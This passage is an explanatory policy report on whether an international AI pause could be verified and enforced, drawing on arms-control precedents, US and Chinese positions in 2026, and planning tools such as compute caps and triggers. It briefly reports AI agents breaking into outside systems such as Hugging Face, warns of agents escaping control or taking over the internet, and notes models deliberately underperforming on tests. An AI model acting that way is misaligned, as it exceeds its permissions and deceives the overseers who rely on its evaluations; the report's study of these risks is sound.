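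| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Nothing outright, since countries set their own targets | National reports | Still in force, though the United States has left twice |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms | Informal pressure from colleagues and funders | About seven months, until scientists agreed on safety rules |
| Bird flu research pause, 2012 | Experiments that might make H5N1 flu spread more easily | The researchers' own promise | About a year |
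| US gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Federal money for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Funding agencies | Three years |

The closest precedent for an informal AI pause between rivals is the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever built, so its scientists had evidently kept working during the moratorium. An AI pause without inspections would have the same weakness, because a government could prepare a training run in secret and start it on the day it left the agreement.

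Inspections were one of the main obstacles when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted them because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, while the Soviets saw each visit as an opportunity to spy. In early 1963, according to an article in War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not figures derived from instruments. That August the two countries signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, and they went on to carry out more than a thousand of them.

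Governments might reach this type of compromise on AI by banning the largest training runs, which they can detect with the least intrusion, and leaving research and smaller runs alone. The 1963 treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but it didn't stop either country from developing new warheads. An AI treaty with a similar gap could last for decades without preventing the development of dangerous capabilities.

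Later arms treaties show that governments can learn to accept inspectors. New START allowed 18 visits a year, far more than Washington had asked for in 1963. But these treaties limited the number or type of weapons and let both sides keep improving what remained. They were also easier to accept because each country already had enough weapons to destroy the other. War on the Rocks points out that an AI race might offer no similar reason for restraint if the winner could gain a lasting monopoly.

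The best evidence for Koonin's view of authoritarian states is the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. After signing it, the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, some of them in a civilian pharmaceutical organisation that served as cover. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Democracies have also abandoned agreements, though by withdrawing openly. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted missile defences, and in 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Chinese negotiators would have reason to ask whether the United States would stay in a pause agreement after its next election.

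### Why the ozone treaty worked better than Kyoto

Koonin relies on climate agreements and doesn't discuss the Montreal Protocol, which is the best counterexample to his argument. Under the protocol, nearly every country gave up a valuable family of chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. The treaty encouraged countries to join and comply by restricting trade with those that stayed out and helping poorer countries pay for the change.

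Some producers still cheated. Atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. Because the ozone layer changes slowly, the treaty survived a breach that took about six years to discover. In Gan's example, a country that cheated on an AI pause would need about a year at most to overtake its rival. Emissions from hidden CFC factories also mix into the atmosphere, where anyone can sample them, and inspectors of an AI pause have nothing comparable.

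The Kyoto Protocol only partly fits Koonin's claim that nations with binding climate commitments later withdrew or quietly revised their targets. Canada withdrew, but every country that stayed in formally met its target for 2008–2012, some because their industries had collapsed after communism and others by buying credits. The larger failure was that the United States never ratified the treaty and China had no target. This still supports Koonin's general point that states prefer promises that demand little of them, but it suggests that governments might refuse to sign a demanding AI pause rather than sign and cheat.

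An AI pause would resemble the ozone treaty in that there are few producers and members could cut outsiders off from the supply chain. Unlike the ozone treaty, it would restrict something that has no full substitute. Existing models can replace much of what customers would lose, but not the military advantage that a government hopes to gain from a better model.

### Pauses that scientists chose

In 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria might spread disease. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. No government had inspected laboratories to enforce the moratorium, but no laboratory is known to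 have ignored it.

That was a small field, and most of its members worked at universities and depended on the same funders and journals. They also gave up only a few months of work. The flu researchers who stopped work in 2012 planned to wait 60 days but waited a year, partly because governments needed time to write rules. The American funding pause of 2014 lasted longer because officials controlled the money, but it did not bind private or foreign laboratories, and officials granted exceptions.

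AI researchers are more numerous, and most of those at the frontier work for competing companies. But employees could make a short halt easier to keep, since a company cannot train a frontier model if its staff refuse to help. These precedents suggest that a pause of a few months to write a specific set of rules is realistic, but they are poor evidence that a ten-year halt between military rivals would work.

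### When inspections are themselves a threat

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a theory of why arms control is so rare. A state will not sign an agreement unless it can see enough to know that its rival is complying. But the same access may reveal where the rival is vulnerable, and the state could exploit that in a later crisis or war. In the 1990s, for example, American intelligence agencies used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government.

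The argument can be put as an inequality. If *a* is the least information that would reassure one side and *b* is the most that the other can safely reveal, an agreement is possible only when

a ≤ b.

In 1963, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would accept at most three. They agreed to ban only the tests that could be verified with almost no inspections.

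The gap between the two values depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles in silos with biotechnology. Silos stay in one place, are easy to recognise and have no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building that houses it may contain many legitimate commercial secrets. This helps explain why governments have never added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, although they also disagreed over export controls and research on defences against biological attack.

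According to War on the Rocks, AI data centres are as visible as factories, but one building may hold commercial products, permitted research and military work. An inspector checking that a training run stayed below a limit might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks were and how a leading company organised its research.

Better technology does not necessarily solve this. AI can find signs of a breach in less data, which lowers *a*, but a rival can use the same AI to work out more from whatever data it receives, which lowers *b*. For example, analysts could combine simple totals of chip use with satellite images, job advertisements and power consumption to work out when a laboratory ran its experiments. A government would also have to consider what its rival might learn from the stored records using AI systems available five years later.

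The proposed remedy is monitoring that reveals a breach and nothing else, and that lets the inspected country confirm what inspectors collected and kept. Cankaya and colleagues designed a network device with this aim, but War on the Rocks calls it conjecture that any such system would work against a determined state. Coe and Vaynman's argument is therefore a more serious obstacle than Koonin's claim that there is nothing to inspect. A government may refuse inspections because there is plenty for inspectors to see.

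### Agreeing only to warn each other

If a pause is too much to agree on, the United States and China might start by warning each other of large training runs. Under a proposal in War on the Rocks, each country would declare in advance any run above a set amount of compute. These runs would be legal as long as the developer declared them and let monitors watch. A jointly governed office would check the declarations against records from chips and lists of chip locations, and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

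Each country would give up the chance to surprise its rivals but could go on building better models, so the agreement would be less demanding than a cap. Koonin's own theory predicts that less demanding commitments last longer, and one Cold War example fits that prediction. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have notified each other before test launches of long-range missiles, and Russia said it would continue to do so even when it suspended New START.

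Exchanging warnings about AI progress appeals to a government only if it expects the competition to continue, doubts that a small lead would become permanent, and worries about having to respond hastily to a surprise. A leading country that expected a decisive victory would have little reason to announce its progress. The United States is ahead and its president talks of winning, so it may be in that position now. If China nearly caught up, Washington would have more to gain from knowing about Chinese training runs.

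Warning alone does little for alignment. It gives researchers no extra time, and a government that learned of a huge run abroad might react by speeding up its own. Warning would be useful mainly as preparation for a later pause. Each country's inspectors would have to count chips and learn to work in the other's data centres, and any pause would require both. Like a cap, the duty to declare would cover less as training became more efficient, and a developer could avoid it by splitting a run among several companies.

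### The American and Chinese positions in December 2026

President Trump rejected Amodei's call within two days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters on September 13, and the next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would let China get ahead. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if they thought they should, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". WYSO reports that Sacks also suspected they were worried about lawsuits.

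Sacks's remark leaves each company free to slow down alone, but competition discourages that. At the United Nations Security Council on September 23, White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

China's government objected to a different part of Amodei's essay, his call to keep limiting China's access to chips while cooperating with it on pacing. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused him of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In these statements, neither Guo nor the newspaper rejected international limits as such, and Guo said all parties should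 work together. At the Security Council, China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks and ways to respond to emergencies. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) likewise describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework.

China therefore sounds more willing than the United States, but its willingness has not been tested. It risks little by supporting a UN framework while the United States is blocking one. Chinese leaders have not publicly offered to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres or to limit training, and they would find it hard to accept a pause that preserved the American lead.

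The United States and China have agreed to exchange views on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but their statements don't mention limits on development. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on September 25, the White House announced the channel and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of superintelligence, its name for AI in general. China's State Council confirmed both in almost the same words, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that development must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

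An incident channel between two governments could stop one from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But the channel can work only as fast as companies find and report incidents, and that took OpenAI months in the Medicare case.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat wider plans on November 10. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)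 quotes the official Chinese account, which says more generally that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

Koonin thinks a comprehensive treaty is futile but recommends narrow agreements, including limits on autonomous weapons and on AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems. The Shenzhen understanding is similarly narrow, although neither country has proposed a way to check compliance. In the same week, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

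### What other governments want

Support for international rules is much stronger outside the two leading powers. On September 21, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a call for control of frontier models, which asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 leaders who endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia but not those of the United States or China. The call doesn't specify the thresholds, and it isn't binding.

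Britain wants to turn this kind of support into an agreement when it leads the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact has four principles: humans can see when AI goes wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and the public benefits. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham drew on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

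The compact's principles would require something closer to the testing and disclosure rules that some countries already have than to a pause, and the first principle assumes a degree of control that nobody knows how to guarantee. The compact would also arrive late. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to November 27–28, 2027, more than 14 months after Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit before acting.

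### The Sanders–Casar bill and public opinion

Some American politicians want to go much further than their president. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies. It would also direct the United States to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls.

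The definition is the weakest part of the bill. It covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Frontier models already outperform experts on many tests, so a court might conclude that the ban covers products people use today. A compute cap would measure danger less accurately, but it would be much easier to tell which systems it covers.

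The summary also doesn't require China to pause before the United States does. The American lead might allow a short pause to write rules, but a new department could use up that time hiring staff. A few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Like other pending bills, it lapses in January 2027.

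American voters seem less opposed to restraint than Koonin's argument implies. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In another 2025 survey, for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. Both surveys came before the break-ins of 2026. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to slower development, and these questions did not cover whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres. The surveys are therefore better evidence of support for domestic safety rules than for a treaty.

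Evidence about Chinese opinion is thinner, because officials and state media speak for the government and scholars have reason to be careful. Still, some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and others joined Western colleagues in declaring that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) published an assessment that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. An assessment from a Chinese university just after a state visit is weak evidence of what Beijing would concede, but it shows that Chinese scholars can support cooperation in public.

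### What could change these positions?

A serious accident is the most obvious event that could persuade rival states to cooperate. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, considers major AI safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before one. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 pushed Washington and Moscow to cooperate, and within ten months they had set up a hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

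Accidents don't always lead to cooperation, though. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and continued its weapons programme. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, both leaders could see the same danger at the same time. An AI accident might fail to bring countries together, as Sverdlovsk did, if the responsible government hid it or if each country blamed the other.

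The type of accident matters too. In late November, a cyberattack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The government believes the attack was AI-enabled, but investigators have not established who was behind it. Attacks like that give governments reasons to strengthen their defences and perhaps to build better AI themselves. A clear case of a model escaping its developer's control would be a better argument for pausing. But Trump dismissed the warnings in September even though he knew OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the next incident would probably have to be much worse to change his mind.

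Technical progress could make a pause easier to agree on, even without a disaster. If engineers showed at a real data centre that they could verify a limit on training without exposing military secrets, governments would lose one good reason to refuse. The US government spends little on this kind of expertise. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WFTV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

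Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the British institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the summit. An agreement there to define reportable incidents or to declare large training runs would be real progress beyond the September statements. A new Congress takes office in January, and several possible 2028 presidential candidates have published plans to regulate AI.

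## How should policy be planned around these limits?

No American or Chinese leader is about to sign a pause, so planners have to decide what to do now without knowing whether their governments will ever want one. Of three plans from 2026, one prepares the tools for a slowdown, another tries to shape AI development without slowing it, and the third focuses on helping society withstand AI's effects.

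### Preparing to slow down without deciding to

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made 23 recommendations in August 2026 for dealing with AI that automates AI research. In a shorter version, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, admit they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They therefore looked for measures that would be worth taking either way. Each should meet five criteria:

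- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The cost criterion rules out an immediate pause but allows a lot of preparation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would receive at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget. It could place staff inside AI companies and subsidise computing for their alignment teams.

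The Institute for Progress proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to work on verification. It estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Hardware is another obstacle because one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The consortium would therefore provide shared equipment for testing. It would also build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

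The most useful proposal is a contest in which each team runs a small cluster of chips under a mock agreement. Teams would win prizes for breaking the agreement undetected or proving that another team had broken it. Researchers have mostly tested power meters and probes against disguises they designed themselves, so hostile competitors would provide much better evidence. The institute accepts that no contest would match the efforts of a major intelligence service.

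Pacing would begin only when AI research crossed a threshold agreed in advance. Companies would then move staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety work, societal defences or serving customers. The institute's examples of thresholds include unusually fast gains from one model to the next, and a set amount of harm from misaligned models over a given period. It wants CAISI to develop proper guidelines.

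Seven of the 23 recommendations would extend the American lead over China, such as through tighter chip controls and more electricity for data centres. The institute puts that lead at about eight months and thinks the best policies might extend it beyond two years. A longer lead would let the United States slow down alone for longer, but China would have less reason to sign an agreement that preserved that lead. The Chinese government has already denounced Amodei for combining chip controls with an offer of cooperation. The consultant George Chen says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that progress on AI and chip controls is much harder than on farm trade.

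### Koonin's realist agenda

Koonin assumes that several countries will build more capable AI whatever any one of them does. He wants American developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show them confidentially to a government body. That body would work like a bank examiner, staying in constant contact with the companies and requiring them to fix problems early. He prefers this to requiring approval before release.

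He would spend public money on protecting infrastructure, countering hostile AI systems and securing model weights. He also wants priority funding for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He argues that companies underfund this research because its benefits are spread widely. He would limit international efforts to narrow agreements, with DNA screening as the template.

Koonin also wants the United States to stay at the frontier, because its companies have real safety research cultures and answer to democratic institutions. That is a reasonable argument about who should hold power, but it is less relevant to alignment. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 came from American companies with large safety teams, and a misaligned model is dangerous whichever country built it.

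### Making society more resilient

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for reforming institutions. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside and with people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They call AI transformative, but expect the speed of its effects on society to depend on how people and organisations change. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, slow clinical trials may still delay treatments, so they ask how regulators could make testing faster.

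They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so alignment is only one of several defences. They call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Their essay launches a research organisation and names few specific defences, but the Institute for Progress proposes some. AI could find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers exploit them, or rewrite old code in a safer programming language. Health agencies could stockpile respirators, run large trials of air-cleaning technology and spend $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens.

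Resilience is useful even when prevention fails, and a country can build it without anyone else's agreement. Fixing a server's security flaws, for example, keeps out both criminals and escaped AI agents. But whether defenders have the advantage depends on the field. In hacking, defenders can use a new model before attackers get it. In biology, the institute warns that attacks are cheaper and quicker to prepare than defences, and that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

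### What would change their advice?

All three plans call for better evidence about AI and stronger defences, and none proposes an immediate pause. They differ over which future to prepare for.

To drop his objections, Koonin would have to believe that inspectors could verify limits on training and that rival governments would gain by keeping to them. A successful trial of inspections at a real data centre, together with a reliable chip count, would answer much of his objection about verification. His objection about rival governments depends on how dangerous those governments think AI is.

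The Institute for Progress thinks the important question is whether automating AI research makes AI improve faster. The evidence was mixed in August. Anthropic's tests showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration. A clear acceleration would be a reason to start pacing, but there would be less reason to prepare for pacing if automation only kept progress at its current speed.

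Kapoor and colleagues distinguish tasks whose answers are easy to check from open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. The Institute for Progress cites contrary evidence from an experiment in which Anthropic's models made much more progress on an open problem in AI safety than two human researchers did in a similar time. But progress in that experiment was measured by a numerical score, which is easy to check, so the result doesn't settle the disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models.

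Even if the agents succeeded, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably also need evidence that institutions could not adapt in time before they supported a slowdown. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

### The case for preparing verification early

Governments may suddenly want verification after a crisis. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks as shocks that quickly produced international cooperation. If an AI crisis did the same now, most of the verification equipment would not be ready.

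*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the most useful tools for a treaty, such as counters inside chips that record how much computing they do, are also the least developed. The paper cites an estimate that these tools would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If work began in January 2027, chips with these tools would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Control over the chip supply chain may be eroding by then, so a government that waits for a crisis may start too late.

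Preparation could also make an agreement more likely. Scher and Thiergart argue that working verification has helped bring about treaties in the past. The United States began Project Vela, its research programme on detecting nuclear explosions, in 1959, four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a comparable project at one of the Department of Energy's laboratories, even if the government is trying to build very powerful AI itself. If the United States and China later concluded that continuing was too dangerous, they would at least have some way to check on each other.

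But early work by one country could make its rival suspicious. The Institute for Progress concedes that foreign governments might trust American equipment less because the US government helped to build it, but still puts speed first. A sensible compromise would be to publish the designs and invite Chinese engineers to attack them, which the two countries could arrange through their new dialogue.

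### Could someone misuse the machinery?

A system that can check what large numbers of chips are doing would appeal to a government that wanted to watch its citizens. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that monitoring inside chips would create at least a "government-mandated security vulnerability" and at worst a government back door into all the computing on those chips. Such monitoring might also push users towards an underground market. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) supports such tools but acknowledges that careless designs could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

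*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replies that a chip built only for verification can't restrict anyone, because its user would know what the chip was verifying and could refuse. But a state could make refusal a crime, and Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a party that refused was breaking the rules.

Off-switches are more dangerous, since whoever controls them can shut down a rival or a critic. The paper suggests letting any one of several major states issue the licence that keeps a chip running, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused. This protects a country with an ally in the group but does little for a dissident whom every member is willing to silence. It also means that one uncooperative member could keep a cheater's chips running.

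Governments could avoid much of this danger by funding power meters, chip registers and network taps now, and leaving off-switches until a treaty specifies who would control them. A power meter on a large data centre cannot read anyone's messages or turn off a chip. Baker and colleagues propose limiting verification to operations that use thousands of chips for months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

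### Set triggers by events

A plan also has to specify when to change course, and forecast dates have been a poor guide. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of results. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. The median AI researcher surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important ones.

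It is safer to tie a policy to something officials can observe, such as a test score or a break-in, than to a predicted date. Governments can't correct for forecasting errors by moving every date earlier, because Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or GDP by now, and that his own forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

The trigger must come early enough for the government to act. If a capability doubles every d months and a government needs L months to respond,

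trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(L/d).

The Institute for Progress reports that the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long people take to do them, doubles about every seven months. If a government needs 14 months to bring a rule into force and wants it in place before models can do 160-hour tasks, it should start when they can do 40-hour tasks. For hacking, where the institute reports doubling about every five months, it would need to start at about 23 hours. These estimates assume steady growth, so a government that expects acceleration should start sooner.

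The triggers should be early signs of danger, because waiting for a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it. Each trigger also needs a date as a backstop, because a lack of reported incidents may only mean that nobody is looking for them.

### A worked plan

A government with frontier developers on its territory might want early warning of dangerous capabilities, fewer misuse incidents and no training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The table gives one instrument for each aim and assesses it against the four tests for a rule.

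| | Early warning | Fewer misuse incidents | No training above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Developers monitor their agents, test models before internal use and report within 72 hours, with government staff on site | Every DNA supplier screens orders and customers | A training cap, with a chip register and meters at declared facilities |
| Is it precise? | Yes, for tests, logs and deadlines | Yes, if an agency keeps the list of dangerous sequences current | Yes, once the law says which stages of training count |
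| Can anyone observe a breach? | Often, through staff on site and whistleblowers | Yes, through disguised test orders | Probably at declared facilities, but seldom at small hidden sites |
| Can the government respond in time? | Yes, if it can suspend internal use | Yes, because suppliers can refuse before shipping | Yes at home, but only within the response window abroad |
| Does compliance achieve the aim? | Mostly, unless models hide what they can do | Partly, because it blocks one route to a biological attack | Only while dangerous models need more compute than the cap allows |

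The early-warning rule would fail if dangerous capabilities first appeared at a company the law didn't cover, or if models deliberately did badly on tests. The government should review the rule at least once a year, and whenever an outsider discovers an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did, or whenever an uncovered company's model passes a warning mark.

DNA screening depends on attackers still having to buy from a supplier. Officials could test it by sending suppliers 300 disguised orders. If the suppliers refused them all, the government could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of similar orders would get through. The number of reported misuse incidents would be a poor measure of success, since better detection can raise it. A review should follow if a supplier accepts even one test order or a new design method gets past the screening software, and a check should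 take place every year even if neither happens.

To limit AI-assisted hacking, the government could require developers to vet customers before giving them the most capable models. This works only until an open-weight model catches up, which the Institute for Progress estimates takes about eight months. Officials should hold a review six months after each major release, and also whenever an open-weight model matches the restricted model's score. They should use the time before open-weight models catch up to repair software.

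The cap depends on nobody being able to hide enough chips to exceed it while the rule lasts. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach the cap. The government should reconsider the cap when a model trained with a third of the compute matches one trained at the limit, and every six months regardless. To notice such a model, officials would have to test models trained well below the cap. If rivals haven't accepted a similar limit, the government should start with the register and meters and delay the cap, since a cap at home would mainly hold back its own developers.

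### If the compute requirement falls tenfold

Suppose training a dangerous model now takes only 10²⁵ FLOP. DNA screening would work about as well as before, because a supplier sees the same order whichever model helped design it. Vetting AI companies' customers would lose much of its value, since more companies could build a comparable model and some would publish the weights. Money for preventing hacking should then move from vetting to fixing software and recovering faster from attacks.

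An early-warning rule that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would miss these models. A threshold of 10²⁵ would catch them but also cover far more models. The government could not place staff in every company, so it would have to place them only at the largest developers and test other companies' models itself, often after release.

The cap would be weakened most, because the hidden site could now train the dangerous model in 29 days instead of 290. To restore the longer wait, inspectors would have to find sites with as few as 1,000 H100s, which is below the point at which satellite enforcement breaks down. Declared facilities would also be harder to police. If inspectors verified 95% of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s, the other 5% could support a dangerous training run in two months instead of 20.

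Lowering the cap to 10²⁵ would restore the legal limit but not the ability to find hidden sites. To find them, the government would need a much more complete chip register, and probably an agreement with its rivals to stop making chips that can train models. If it could get neither, it should treat the cap as a way to delay large, visible projects and rely more on resilience. The Institute for Progress thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, while Tadepalli's central estimate implies a tenfold improvement every two and a half years. Either way, chips with built-in counters would become widespread only years after the compute needed to train a given model had fallen tenfold.
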